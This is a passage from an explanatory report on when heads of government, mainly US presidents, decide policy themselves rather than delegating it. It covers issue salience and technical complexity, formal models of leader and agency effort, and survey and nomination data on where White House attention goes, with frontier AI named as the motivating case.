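# When heads of government decide policy themselves: issue salience, technical complexity and the case of frontier AI

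## What counts as a head of government deciding a policy personally?

A head of government leads a country's executive. In the United States this is the president, in most parliamentary systems the prime minister, and in China, in practice, the general secretary of the Communist Party. Their time is limited, and American federal agencies issue more regulations each year, thousands of them, than any president could read. A common view in political science is that leaders therefore personally shape the few issues that the public or their rivals care about, while technical matters go by default to agencies, where the specialists work.

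Whether that view is right matters for policy on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If an agency writes the rules for such models, the temperament of the president or prime minister hardly matters. If the leader decides, it may matter a great deal, depending on the decision. In *Presidential Decision Making*, Pfiffner (2005) compares two choices that George W. Bush made. Arguably, he writes, any president would have responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001 by striking al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, but another president, Al Gore in particular, would have been much less likely to invade Iraq. Bush took part in both decisions, so a leader's involvement does not guarantee that temperament will matter much.

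It can be hard to establish that a leader took part in a decision, because news reports often attribute decisions to "the White House", which can mean anyone from the president to a junior aide.

### Agency, staff and leader

An American agency is a government body, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), that carries out the laws in a particular field. The president appoints its leaders, usually with the Senate's consent. Career civil servants, who stay on from one president to the next, do most of the work.

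Many agencies write regulations, also called rules. *Contemporary Regulatory Policy* (Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist, 2006) uses the word for policies that govern economic activity and its consequences at the level of an industry, a firm or an individual. A regulation, such as a limit on power plant emissions, binds people much as a statute does, but a president cannot simply write one. *Presidential Brokering in the Regulatory State* (Nou, 2025) points out that only an agency authorized by Congress can issue a rule, and that by some estimates doing so takes two years or more on average.

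The White House staff, by contrast, work directly for the president. Troy, a former aide to George W. Bush, writes in *How the White House Makes Policy* that about 1,800 people have desks in the White House complex. Most are career officials in bodies such as the Office of Management and Budget, and only a few hundred are White House staff in the popular sense. Nou puts that smaller group at around 400 in recent decades. These staff need no Senate confirmation, and their only duty is to serve the sitting president. The budget office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy also belong to the president's wider staff, but they have their own legal duties and Senate-confirmed heads, so they are a little less tied to the president's wishes.

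Several levels of committees sit between the agencies and the president. Officials from the agencies and the White House meet first at a working level. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to deputy secretaries, then to cabinet secretaries and senior aides, and only then, if at all, to the president. Troy cites a report that under President Obama officials settled 95% of key national-security decisions before they even reached the cabinet level. This is a single figure from one field, and Troy attributes it largely to a national security adviser who pushed hard to resolve things early, but it gives an idea of how many decisions officials can make in a president's name without involving the president.

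### Why issues that cross departments go to the White House

Keith Hennessey, who directed George W. Bush's National Economic Council, has explained why cabinet secretaries do not make more of the big decisions. His main reason is that most big domestic issues affect several departments, and it makes little sense to let one secretary decide matters for which others are responsible. He gives the example of a rise in fuel tax, which affects roads and railways, economic growth, pollution and energy supply, and no single department covers all of these.

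Rank and loyalty also matter. Hennessey says cabinet secretaries will not readily take orders from one another but will take them from White House aides, who seem to speak for the president. Departments have their own interests, and nobody at the Treasury or the EPA has the job of weighing the president's whole agenda. The aides also work down the hall from the president, while some secretaries are more than a mile away.

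None of this depends on how technical an issue is. A dull question may well end up with the staff if it touches four departments, while a well-known one that falls within a single department may stay there, at least for a while.

Centralization means moving policy work from departments and agencies to the leader's own office, whether or not the leader takes part. In the United States, the official White House staff began with six advisers in 1939 and had passed 500 by the time Richard Nixon left office, according to Brookings' *Cabinet secretaries versus the White House staff*. Nixon's aides drew up his main welfare proposal in the White House, although there was a department for welfare. The next three presidents each promised to return power to the cabinet, but none reversed the trend.

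Hennessey allows that White House staff sometimes seize power for their own reasons, but he holds that it is usually the president who centralizes, because he wants to make the big decisions himself. Hennessey's view may reflect his own time as a White House aide, and officials at one agency described something rather different. *Inside the Administrative State* (Bressman and Vandenbergh, 2006) reports interviews with 30 of the 34 living people who had held the EPA's top political posts under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton. Nearly all of them (93%) said that White House offices other than the one that formally reviews regulations took part in the agency's rulemaking. Up to 19 offices did so, often on opposite sides. They concentrated on a small number of big rules and left many others alone, and the president himself seldom got involved.

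This supports half of the common view. The White House picked out the high-profile rules, but its staff, rather than the president, usually made the decisions that left the agency. But the finding covers only one agency, whose former managers had some reason to resent interference, and Clinton sent the EPA few of the formal directives that he sent to other agencies. Presidents may have made more of the decisions themselves elsewhere.

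The law does not settle the matter either. Kagan, a former Clinton aide, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that when Congress gives a decision to an executive official, the president may generally direct how that official decides. Other scholars regard the president as only an overseer in such cases. Strauss notes that Bressman and Vandenbergh, in writing of "presidential control", leave open whether the EPA's managers took White House requests as orders or as strong political advice. *Pushing Back Against Presidential Power* (Legal Planet, 2017) would let an agency head refuse, so that the president has to either back down or dismiss the official and accept the political damage. The same post, drawing on Kagan, contrasts Clinton's White House, which deferred to agencies on scientific questions, with Donald Trump's, which did not. If that is right, leaving technical questions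 to experts is a habit that a president can drop.

### Salience and complexity

Salience is how much an issue matters to a given group, compared with other issues. We need to specify the group because voters, journalists, lobbyists and officials care about different things. Technical complexity is how much specialist knowledge a person needs to foresee what a policy choice will do.

Salience and technical complexity are separate dimensions, though people often talk as if popular issues were at one end of a line and technical ones at the other. The political scientist William Gormley made this point about regulation in 1986, and named each of the four combinations for the kind of politics it tends to produce. The everyday examples here are not his.

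| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Low salience | Licensing barbers ("street-level politics") | Safety standards for car parts ("board room politics") |
| High salience | Banning smoking in bars ("hearing room politics") | Approving a vaccine in a pandemic ("operating room politics") |

Few people other than barbers care about barbers' licenses, but anyone can understand what a license requirement does. Standards for car parts attract just as little attention, but it takes an engineer to write them. Almost everyone has a view on smoking in bars and can foresee roughly what a ban would change. The whole country may be waiting for a decision on a new vaccine, but hardly anyone outside the drug regulator can read the trial data.

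The common view is clear about two of the four boxes. Leaders should take up the smoking ban, if it falls to national government at all, and leave the car parts alone. For the vaccine, the common view supports either answer. Issues can also move between boxes. One bad accident can draw public attention to a car part without making the engineering any easier.

### Delegation, and how it comes undone

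Delegation means leaving a decision to someone else. This can happen by law, as when Congress leaves a rule to an agency, or by instruction. Feinstein and Nou's *Strategic Subdelegation* describes an associate administrator who has used a standing 1985 delegation of the agency head's authority to withdraw proposed rules on car components and delay the start of tougher safety standards. A leader can also delegate by not attending to something, which is probably the most common way. One of Bressman and Vandenbergh's interviewees said the EPA did a hundred different things with very little White House involvement.

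A leader who has delegated a decision can usually take it back. Obama told his attorney general, Eric Holder, to decide on legal grounds how to try detainees held at Guantánamo Bay. According to Brookings, Holder chose to try some of the September 11 suspects in a criminal court in New York City. There was an uproar, members of Congress threatened to legislate, and the White House staff persuaded Obama that the political damage mattered more than Holder's independence. More people now cared about the decision, but the legal question was no simpler than before.

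### Four levels of involvement

This report compares leaders across cases using a rough four-step scale of how much they did: the leader is uninvolved, approves, chooses among options, or initiates. The scale is a working device for this comparison and does not come from the literature.

A leader is uninvolved when an agency or the staff settle the matter on their own. Hennessey told McKenzie (2017) in *The Essentials of Making Presidential Decisions* that a president never sees the easy decisions, because the advisers already agree on the answer, though they sometimes run one past the president for signoff. Signoff is the second step, in which the leader approves a single recommendation and could in principle refuse it.

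The third step is choosing among options, as in a case that Nou reconstructs from internal papers. In 1996 Congress tightened the test for children's disability benefits, and the Social Security Administration had to write a rule setting how strict it would be. That November, the budget office and the president's domestic policy staff sent Clinton a memorandum with five options. The starting point was an estimate that 190,000 children would lose their benefits, saving $8.4 billion over six years. The budget office favored a milder rule, which would reduce that number to 145,000 and cost $2.4 billion more. The domestic policy staff wanted to reduce it to 100,000, for $4.2 billion more.

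Clinton had a real choice, with large sums and many families at stake, but his staff had framed it for him. The agency had described the problem mainly as one of fair procedure, and the domestic policy staff recast it as a trade-off between money and children. People who write the options can steer the result, even when the leader decides carefully.

A leader initiates a policy when he or she puts it on the agenda, or sets its direction, before anyone has drawn up options. Trump's proposal in February 2025 that the United States take over Gaza appears to be an example. Nou quotes *New York Times* reporting that there had been no working groups and no meetings with the State Department or the Pentagon beforehand. This suggests the idea was Trump's, although someone outside the usual process may have given it to him.

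The scale measures what leaders do, which is not quite the same as their influence. Troy writes that Ronald Reagan's domestic policy adviser kept notebooks of Reagan's campaign statements and that officials worked from them. One budget director felt he could predict from the notebooks what Reagan would do in almost any circumstance. Reagan could be uninvolved in a decision and still get roughly what he wanted. But in such a case his published program shaped the outcome, and his mood or judgment on the day played no part.

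### What evidence can place a decision on the scale

A president's signature isn't enough to show that he decided a policy personally, because presidents sign a great many documents, and agency staff draft a good share of the executive orders among them. A speech is hardly better evidence. Bressman and Vandenbergh, drawing on Kagan's account, report that Clinton regularly announced agency actions as his own, whether or not he had ordered them. Part of his aides' incentive to get involved in agency policy was "to feed the schedule of presidential announcements."

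Drafting records, which include memoranda, successive drafts and notes in the margin, are the best evidence. They show which options the leader saw and who wrote those options, and their authors did not yet know the outcome. An official diary can confirm whom the leader met and for how long, but it rarely records what anyone wanted. Memoirs do, but their writers have reputations to protect. Pfiffner, writing while Bush was still in office, had to rely on insiders' books and accounts the White House had authorized, and he cautioned that each author had a particular perspective.

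Less evidence is available for recent decisions. The public can generally request an American president's papers only from five years after the president leaves office, so researchers must rely mostly on news reports from the time. Reporters depend on officials who may want to credit the leader or shift the blame. News accounts are more convincing when they include details such as who was in the room and what the leader rejected, and when the source has nothing to gain from the story. If a signing ceremony is the only evidence, it is safest to conclude just that the leader approved the policy.

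## Why would salience pull a decision up to the leader and complexity push it down?

Most explanations of why leaders make some decisions themselves begin with the limits on their attention.

### Scarce attention

Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel Prize in economics for research on how organizations make decisions, argued that attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. A person can concentrate on one problem at a time, or at most a few. An organization can handle many at once by dividing up the work, so that one office inspects meat while another checks bridges. In computing terms, the organization processes problems in parallel, while a person processes them serially.

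Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner applied this idea to government, notably in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Most of the time, specialized offices and committees handle their own issues in parallel. When an issue becomes urgent enough, it goes up to the leaders, who must set something else aside to deal with it. On this account, salience largely determines how soon leaders take up an issue. For example, ignoring bridge inspections does a president no political harm until a bridge collapses. Nicholas Bednar and David Lewis likewise argue that presidents put their limited effort into some agencies and neglect others.

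But when the work is divided up, each agency or congressional committee sees only its own side of a problem, as May, Jochim and Pump (2013) point out in *Political Limits to the Processing of Policy Problems*. Climate change, for instance, depends on farming and forestry as much as on fossil fuels. Specialized offices can handle many problems efficiently, but they do badly with those that span several policy areas.

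Many-sided problems, such as the fuel tax in Hennessey's example, therefore tend to reach the leader, while problems that take an engineer to understand tend to be settled at lower levels.

Policymakers may also focus on just one part of an issue. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 damaged both the ocean and the fishing communities of the Gulf of Mexico, but policymakers concentrated on what BP would pay to local economies. May and colleagues explain such selective attention partly by who is organized. They cite research by Thomas Birkland showing that disasters hold policymakers' attention for long only when organized groups make use of them. A leader may therefore take up the part of an issue that has vocal advocates and leave the rest to the agencies.

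### Who takes part, and what goes wrong

Scarce attention explains why leaders leave most issues alone, but not who decides those issues instead. Gormley addressed this with his four kinds of politics, arguing that each has its own participants, criteria for choosing a policy and typical failures. Later research and events provide examples of the failures one might expect.

Hearing room politics covers issues that are salient but easy to understand, like a ban on smoking in bars. Elected politicians, citizens' groups and journalists dominate because anyone can join the argument and many people want to. Experts have little advantage. The risk is that politicians choose whatever sounds best in public, even if it works badly.

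In board room politics, the issue is complex and few people care about it, so company executives and senior officials settle it between them. The main danger here is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Eisner and colleagues recount Samuel Huntington's classic example, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railroads. Farmers, who shipped their crops by rail, at first strongly influenced the rates it set. In the early twentieth century they lost political power and railroad regulation became less salient, so the commission turned to the railroads for support. A 1920 law then required it to enforce minimum rates meant to guarantee the industry's profits.

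Pepper Culpepper gave a more general account in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He argued that business usually gets its way when voters are not paying attention. Managers know more than politicians about the rules, and they can use that knowledge in lobbying and in informal working groups. Once the public starts to care, politicians have a reason to overrule them, and expertise counts for less. If Culpepper is right, decisions on dull technical issues that a leader ignores may go to the regulated companies as much as to neutral specialists.

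This argument can be taken too far. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that industry representatives helped write many regulatory laws from the start, which would make the decline in salience less important. Eisner and colleagues also doubt that capture is much of a threat at newer agencies such as the EPA. These agencies impose large costs across the economy, so the companies they regulate tend to fight them, and advocacy groups can challenge them in court.

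Street-level politics concerns issues that are neither salient nor complex, and mostly involves junior officials and the people they deal with. Nobody else is watching, so an inspector can be arbitrary or play favorites. People already in a trade can also use its rules to keep out competitors. Eisner and colleagues mention barbers and taxi drivers, whose licensing rules often make it hard for newcomers to enter, so established operators can charge more.

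That leaves operating room politics, where the public cares a lot, the issue takes specialist knowledge, and both politicians and experts are active. Posner and Conlan, in *The Politics of Expertise*, call experts "the new plumbers of the policy process". Leaders now have to answer for whether programs succeed in fields such as financial regulation and health care, and they need people who understand how those programs work.

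The common view gives no clear answer when an issue is both salient and complex, as with a pandemic vaccine. Frontier AI may be another such issue, depending on whose attention we use to measure salience.

The financial crisis of 2008, for example, began in banking and soon spread to insurance, securities and the government's budget. According to May and colleagues, the congressional committees that normally dealt with banking could not handle it in time, and power became concentrated in the secretary of the Treasury and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Committees did not fight over jurisdiction as they often do in a crisis. Congress more or less gave up its role in making and overseeing policy at the height of the crisis, and in the 2010 elections its members struggled to explain their votes for the bailouts.

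In that case, the decisions moved up to senior officials with the relevant expertise, and elected politicians had to defend choices they had hardly shaped. This account is mainly about Congress, so it does not establish how much George W. Bush did himself. But it shows that a decision can move far above its usual level without the head of government making it.

Some statistical evidence supports sorting issues in this way. *Salience, Complexity, and State Resistance to Federal Mandates* examined why American states resisted four federal laws, including the Affordable Care Act and the REAL ID Act, which sets standards for driver's licenses. The characteristics of citizens, elected officials and specialized interest groups all helped to explain the resistance, so several kinds of participants seem to matter. However, the study covers state governments, which may behave differently from a president.

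### Formal and real authority

Gormley's scheme does not predict whether politicians or experts will prevail when an issue is both salient and complex. For that we can use an economic model that Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published in 1997. It covers any boss and subordinate, but Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2015) adapted it to presidents and agencies in *Quitting in Protest*.

The model separates formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A subordinate who knows more than the boss may have real authority even though the boss has the final say.

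Suppose a leader with formal authority has many options to choose from. Some would be disastrous, and nobody can tell which without studying them. The leader and the agency both study the options. The leader learns enough to decide with probability *E*, and the agency with probability *e*. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the leader learns enough, the leader picks his or her favorite option.
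- If only the agency learns enough, it recommends its own favorite. The leader accepts, because this is better than doing nothing and much safer than guessing. The agency then has real authority.
- If neither learns enough, nothing changes.

The leader and the agency may want different things. The model represents this with *α*, the chance that the agency's favorite option is also the leader's. *B* is the value to the leader of getting that favorite option, or in other words the stakes. Learning costs the leader *kE*²/2, where a higher *k* means that the issue is harder to learn about. The cost rises faster and faster as *E* grows, since it takes more work to become fully informed than to get a rough idea. The leader's expected payoff is then

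*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *kE*²/2

The first term is what the leader gets by deciding well, and the second is what the leader can expect from relying on the agency. A little more effort by the leader brings a benefit of *B*(1 − *αe*), which is the stakes minus what the agency would have delivered anyway. It costs *kE*. The leader should keep learning until the two are equal, which gives

*E* = *B*(1 − *αe*)/*k*

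*E* is a probability, so it can't go above 1. If the agency's favorite is also the leader's half the time (*α* = 0.5) and the agency learns enough 80% of the time (*e* = 0.8), the term in brackets is 0.6. The leader's best effort then depends on the stakes and the difficulty as follows.

| Stakes (*B*) | Difficulty of learning (*k*) | Leader's best effort (*E*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.15 |
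| 4 | 4 | 0.6 |

If we read *B* as salience and *k* as technical complexity, the table shows both halves of the common view. Making an issue four times as complex cuts the leader's effort to a quarter, and then making it four times as salient brings the effort back to where it started. The middle row might be a safety standard for car parts, and the bottom row a pandemic vaccine. When an issue is high on both, the leader's effort depends on how high salience is relative to complexity, so the model gives no general answer.

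This reading is an interpretation, since Aghion and Tirole did not write about salience. A leader's stakes depend on personal convictions as well as public opinion, so *B* may be high for an issue that voters ignore. How hard an issue is to learn also depends on the leader. A former central banker would find bank regulation easier to learn than most prime ministers would.

*E* can also be misleading about who does the learning. In the later version of *Quitting in Protest*, Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020) count the work of White House staff, such as commissioning studies and consulting experts, on the president's side. A high *E* therefore shows that the decision left the agency, but the staff may have studied the issue thoroughly without the president thinking about it.

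Apart from the effects of salience and complexity, the formula implies that leaders should interfere more with agencies they disagree with. In the top row of the table, the leader's best effort falls from 0.6 to 0.28 if *α* is 0.9 and rises to 0.92 if *α* is 0.1.

Cameron and colleagues make the disagreement more precise by placing policies on a line, with existing policy at 0 and each person's ideal policy at some point along it. A new policy's value to someone is how much closer it is to their ideal than existing policy is. If the president's ideal is 10, an informed president can impose 10. But if only the official is informed, the official can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An official whose ideal is 7 will offer 7, which suits the president fairly well. An official whose ideal is 25 can offer almost 20, which is barely better for the president than changing nothing. The president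 therefore loses much more by being uninformed when the official is an extremist.

### How agencies respond

The table holds the agency's effort fixed, but that effort matters only if the leader has not already learned enough to decide. In the model, the agency's effort is therefore proportional to 1 − *E*, the chance that the leader will have to rely on the agency. The more the leader intervenes, the less reason the agency has to study the issue.

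Suppose the agency's effort is 0.8 when the leader's is 0.15, as in the middle row. If the stakes rise and the leader's effort increases to 0.6, the agency's effort falls to about 0.38. With less help from the agency, the leader has a reason to work even harder, which discourages the agency further. With these numbers, the process ends only when the leader does all the work and the agency does none.

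Few leaders would have time for that. If the leader stops at 0.6, the chance of getting his or her favorite option rises from 49% to 68%, but the chance that either of them has learned enough to make a sensible decision falls from 83% to 75%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a leader can gain from stepping in even as the government becomes less able to act.

Cameron and colleagues also find that a president's initiative replaces an official's, although in their model total effort is higher when both work. Cameron and de Figueiredo cite similar results from models of other institutions, which suggest that agencies will propose fewer policies if courts often strike them down, and that officials who get little discretion from Congress may not bother to become experts. These results are all theoretical and assume that officials work mainly to influence policy, but an official who takes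 pride in good analysis might carry on regardless.

### When does a decision go to the staff?

Andrew Rudalevige, a political scientist who studies the presidency, offered a more practical theory in *Managing the President's Program* (2002). He compared a president to a company deciding whether to make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. A president needs reliable information about what a policy would do, which can come from the White House staff or from the agencies. The president should centralize when the staff can supply it more easily. Rudalevige called this contingent centralization and tested it on presidents' proposals to Congress over several decades.

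The president's staff have the advantage when an issue involves several departments, or when the president wants something new that no agency has worked on. They are also more reliable when an agency would otherwise have to judge its own future, such as a plan to merge it with another agency. Agencies have the advantage on technical matters because they employ the specialists. So the same president might have the staff write one bill and leave the next to a department.

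The comparison also depends on politics. Cameron and de Figueiredo note that agencies differ widely in ideology. A Republican and a Democratic president may therefore make different choices about the same agency, even on the same issue.

In this theory, technical complexity makes White House staff less useful relative to an agency, which helps keep policy work out of the White House. The theory does not cover whether the president reads the staff's memo, for which salience probably matters more. The White House can also hire its own specialists, which makes information easier for the staff to get and weakens the push toward the agencies, though the president may understand the issue no better than before.

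### When salience keeps leaders away

Salience can also give leaders a reason to stay out of a decision. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Politicians therefore often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, and one way to avoid blame is to let someone else decide.

Salience can also lead elected politicians to hand a decision to someone else. Nearly everyone in Washington agreed that the United States had too many military bases, but no member of Congress wanted to lose the one at home, where a closure would be highly salient. So from 1988, Congress let an independent commission draw up a list of bases to close, which politicians could accept or reject only as a whole.

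We can add this to the model. Let *L* be the blame that a leader expects from deciding personally and would escape if the agency decided. The leader's best effort becomes

*E* = (*B*(1 − *αe*) − *L*)/*k*

In the bottom row of the table, setting *L* at 2 reduces the leader's effort from 0.6 to 0.1. Salience can raise both the stakes and the blame, so it may draw a leader in or drive the leader away. Leaders should be most willing to act when they can gain credit, and least willing when any choice will anger a large group. Similarly, May and colleagues argue that policymakers facing two opposed coalitions are reluctant to side with one unless they have a compelling reason.

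Handing over a decision protects a leader only if the public accepts that someone else made it. Obama left the trials of the Guantánamo detainees to Holder, but the White House still faced the uproar. If voters will blame the president whoever decides, *L* disappears and the president might as well make the decision.

Salience can also draw decisions toward the legislature rather than the leader. In *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, Lavertu studied American laws enacted from 1947 through 1992. He measured salience with a Gallup question that asks people to name, in their own words, the country's most important problem. Congress gave the executive branch less discretion on the issues people were most likely to name over the long run, and tended to set up agencies with more protection from political interference. Once he accounted for this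 long-run measure, an issue's salience when a law was enacted made little or no difference.

This finding suggests that salience alone does not bring an issue to the president. If the public has cared about an issue for decades, Congress may already have written detailed rules and shielded the agency that applies them from the president, which leaves the president less to decide. Congress is less likely to have set such limits on an issue that has suddenly become important.

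### What leader control gains and costs

If leaders can take over technical decisions when the stakes are high enough, the next question is whether they should. Kagan made the best-known case in favor in *Presidential Administration*. One of her two main arguments is that presidential control makes government more accountable. Voters choose the president but not the heads of agencies, and a president who answers to the whole country has more reason than an agency to look beyond narrow interests. When the president directs an agency openly, voters also know whom to hold responsible. She also argues that presidential control makes government more effective, because agencies are often slow and attached to existing policy, while a president can set priorities and get several agencies to work toward the same goal.

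Cameron and de Figueiredo describe a drawback that builds up over time. Their model has a president and a career official, and it distinguishes policy targets from policy proposals. A target is a goal anyone can want, such as peace in the Middle East. A proposal is a plan the government could carry out, and producing one takes research and legal work that may fail. The official and the president's side each try to produce a proposal, and the president chooses among the results. The official then either stays to carry out the policy or resigns. The process repeats after an election.

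In the paper's terms, "zealots" are officials who care about policy, while "slackers" care only about their pay. A zealot who hates the president's policy cannot stop it by resigning, but can avoid taking part in it and so keep "clean hands". A zealot who resigns also gives up any influence over later policy.

The line of policies used earlier helps show which officials leave. Suppose existing policy is at 0, two officials have ideals of 4 and 15, and a president imposes a policy at −10. Both officials count this as a loss of 10. The next president may be on their side and impose 10. The official at 15 would count that as a gain of 10 compared with existing policy, and so has a good reason to wait. The official at 4 would count it as a loss of 2, because 10 is 6 away from that official's ideal and existing policy is only 4 away. This more moderate official has much less reason to wait and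 is more likely to resign.

As the parties alternate in power, moderates who care about policy keep leaving. In the extreme case, only committed extremists and slackers remain. The exception is that some very moderate officials stay under a president on their own side because they hope to produce a milder policy later.

Presidents centralize anyway because it is in their short-term interest. They get the policy now, while much of the damage to the agency comes later and may fall on a successor. This conclusion depends partly on an assumption Cameron and colleagues make in the 2015 version of the model, that a president considers only the current term. A president who cared about the state of the agencies in ten years might centralize less.

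Cameron and de Figueiredo cite evidence on what officials really do, beginning with the first year of Trump's first term. By one report they cite, more than half of the career diplomats in the two highest ranks left the State Department that year. Several senior EPA officials with more than thirty years' service also left. These cases are striking, but people with such long careers may have been close to retirement anyway. More systematic studies they also cite found that departures rise after the presidency changes party, especially among senior civil servants and those whose views differ most from the new president's.

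That supports the claim that officials leave over policy. It fits less well with the prediction that the most extreme opponents will stay and wait. It also does not show that centralization is the cause, since officials might leave because they dislike the new president's goals, whoever writes the policy. A better test would compare agencies that the White House directed closely with agencies that it left alone under the same president. The model also excludes sabotage, although real officials who disagree with a policy can delay it or leak it to the press without resigning.

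Kagan's case for accountability also has a weak point, because it works best when the president makes the decision personally and the public knows it. Bressman and Vandenbergh's interviewees said that it was usually White House aides who stepped in at the EPA. Voters can hardly hold a president to account for an aide's decision that they have never heard of.

The benefits and harms of leader control, like the leader's effort, depend on salience and complexity. Leader control improves accountability most when the public is watching. Discouraging experts does the most harm on technical issues, where a leader most needs their knowledge. A leader's control is therefore easiest to justify over something like a smoking ban and hardest over standards for car parts. With a pandemic vaccine, the public has good reason to want an elected leader to take responsibility, but the leader needs to keep the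 experts who can read the trial data.

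## Where do American presidents put their attention?

An ideal test of the common view would rate a large sample of decisions for salience and technical complexity, and record what the president personally did about each one. No such dataset seems to exist. Researchers have instead counted nominations, executive orders and White House meetings, or asked officials how much attention their agencies get from the White House. These measures show something about where attention goes, but most cannot separate the president's own attention from that of the people who work for the president.

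### Which posts do presidents fill first?

A president who takes over from the other party has more than a thousand Senate-confirmed posts to fill and cannot fill them all at once. Bednar and Lewis (2023), in *Presidential Investment in the Administrative State*, used the speed of nominations as a sign of where the White House focused its effort. They covered the first terms of George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, though their data on Biden stop after 534 days. The four presidents started with a combined 4,491 vacancies and made nominations for 3,421. The average wait for a nomination was at least 509 days, counting posts without a nominee as if they had received one when the period ended.

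Bednar and Lewis argue that voters reward presidents for new policies but rarely notice how well an agency works until it fails. Their argument implies that presidents will hurry to fill policymaking posts and posts in agencies that carry out their main promises, and leave the rest for later.

To test this, they used a Cox model, which estimates how likely a vacant post is to receive a nominee at any given moment. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient in the model gives a ratio. A ratio of 1.5 means one kind of vacant post is 50% more likely than a comparable post to receive a nominee at that moment, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The table shows two versions of the model, each with 3,871 cases.

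| Kind of post | Comparing across departments | Comparing within departments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.63, a ratio of 1.88 | 0.46, a ratio of 1.58 |
| Management | −0.25, a ratio of 0.78 | −0.43, a ratio of 0.65 |
| Any post in an agency that handles a presidential priority | 0.26, a ratio of 1.30 | 0.06, a ratio of 1.06 |

Policy posts deal mainly with legislation, policy planning or law, while management posts deal mainly with finance, purchasing or personnel. Within departments, a policy post was nearly 60% more likely than other posts to receive a nominee at a given moment, and a management post was about a third less likely. Both results are statistically significant in both versions. But they show only that presidents would rather make policy than run agencies, and provide little evidence of which policies presidents care about.

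The bottom row bears more directly on where presidents put their attention. Bednar and Lewis counted an agency as a priority if it carried out policies in the president's fullest statement of his agenda from around the election. Across departments, posts in priority agencies were about 30% more likely to receive a nominee. When Bednar and Lewis compared posts within the same department, the difference fell to 6% and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error for that comparison runs from roughly 14% less likely to 32% more likely, so the data cannot rule out a fairly large effect. Perhaps presidents hurry to staff a whole department when one of its bureaus matters to them, which a comparison within departments would miss. Or some departments may fill up faster for reasons unrelated to priorities.

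Ideology had a clearer effect. At any given moment, presidents were about a quarter less likely to nominate someone to an agency ideologically far from them than to one close to them. Obama took 134 days on average to choose nominees for the EPA and 191 for the Department of Homeland Security, while Trump took 384 and 250. But a slow nomination is not always a sign of indifference. Trump cared about environmental regulation and wanted less of it, and leaving an agency without leaders may suit a president who wants it to do less.

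Public concern about an issue does not guarantee that presidents will fill the relevant post quickly. Bednar and Lewis (2023) point out in *Voters rarely care about "good governance" until it affects them directly* that the Drug Enforcement Administration had no Senate-confirmed head for more than five years between 2015 and 2021, when it was facing heavy criticism over the opioid crisis. Presidents may still have worked on opioids in other ways.

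The slow management nominations also have an innocent explanation. A former personnel official from the Obama White House told Bednar and Lewis that policy posts mattered more partly because career officials often stand in competently as managers. This account is better evidence of how the personnel office sets its priorities than of how Obama spent his time.

### What do agency officials report?

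Much White House influence leaves no public record, so some researchers have asked the officials subject to it. Kiker and Lewis (2017), in *Policy Making and the President's Enforcement Power*, used a 2014 survey answered by 3,551 senior federal officials, about a quarter of those who received it. It included a question about how much direct influence "the president/White House" had over their agency's enforcement priorities, meaning which violations of the law it pursues first. These choices matter because no agency can pursue every violation. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, had enough money to deport only about 4% of unauthorized immigrants.

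Officials rated the influence of the White House and Congress on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). The White House averaged 1.48 across agencies, between "little" and "some", and Congress averaged 1.78. The White House averaged 2.20 in agencies that handled a presidential priority and 1.33 in the others. The gap was still 0.71 after Kiker and Lewis controlled for the agencies' ideology and legal structure, where officials worked and how long they had been there. Officials reported some of the highest White House influence at the agencies responsible for Obama's health care law, immigration enforcement and veterans' hospitals, which had recently been through a scandal over delays in treatment.

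This is probably the strongest statistical evidence that White House attention follows a president's priorities. However, Kiker and Lewis counted an agency as a priority if Obama had mentioned its policies in his 2014 State of the Union address or if it had failed conspicuously in public. The White House is more likely to mention an agency's policies in the speech if it is already busy with that agency, so its influence may partly explain why the agency counted as a priority. The same agencies also reported more influence from Congress, which suggests that these issues attracted politicians in general.

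The survey also allows a rough check on the Aghion–Tirole model, which predicts that disagreement with an agency matters more when the stakes are higher. Among the agencies that handled Obama's priorities, officials in the more conservative ones reported more White House influence, while ideology made little difference among other agencies. This fits the model, although the estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

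The 2020 survey that Bednar and Lewis analyzed asked how much effort the White House spent ensuring that an agency had what it needed to carry out its mission. More than half of the 1,216 officials who answered said none or little, and 21% said a good bit or a great deal. Slightly over half gave congressional committees one of those top two ratings. Ratings of White House effort varied widely by agency. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 0.81 at the International Trade Administration and 3.51 at the Farm Service Agency.

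Being a presidential priority seemed to help only agencies with a conservative reputation. Bednar and Lewis estimate that officials at high-priority conservative agencies, such as the Navy, reported about 0.6 more support than officials at conservative agencies that mattered less to Trump. Officials at high-priority liberal agencies, such as the foreign aid agency USAID, reported about 0.1 less than those at other liberal agencies. The statistical evidence for this contrast is borderline, but the contrast fits cases like the EPA, which mattered to Trump because he wanted to restrain it.

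A president can therefore have a great deal of influence over an agency without supporting it. One who overrules an agency every week, for example, may give it no help at all, and the 2020 survey would record that president as inattentive.

The survey is also limited because only 9% of the officials invited completed it, and it covers one president near the end of his term. Officials' politics seem to have affected their answers too, since Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely to report substantial support from Trump's White House. The skills of an agency's workforce made no detectable difference to the support its officials reported. Bednar and Lewis suggest that the White House may not know which agencies are working well.

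### Who writes the president's policies?

Rudalevige (2023) quotes Franklin Roosevelt, then a department official, as saying that no president "has time to coordinate the hundreds of items of the different departments" before they go to Congress. Presidents have since acquired a large staff to do the coordinating, and many scholars came to believe that policymaking was moving steadily from the departments into the White House.

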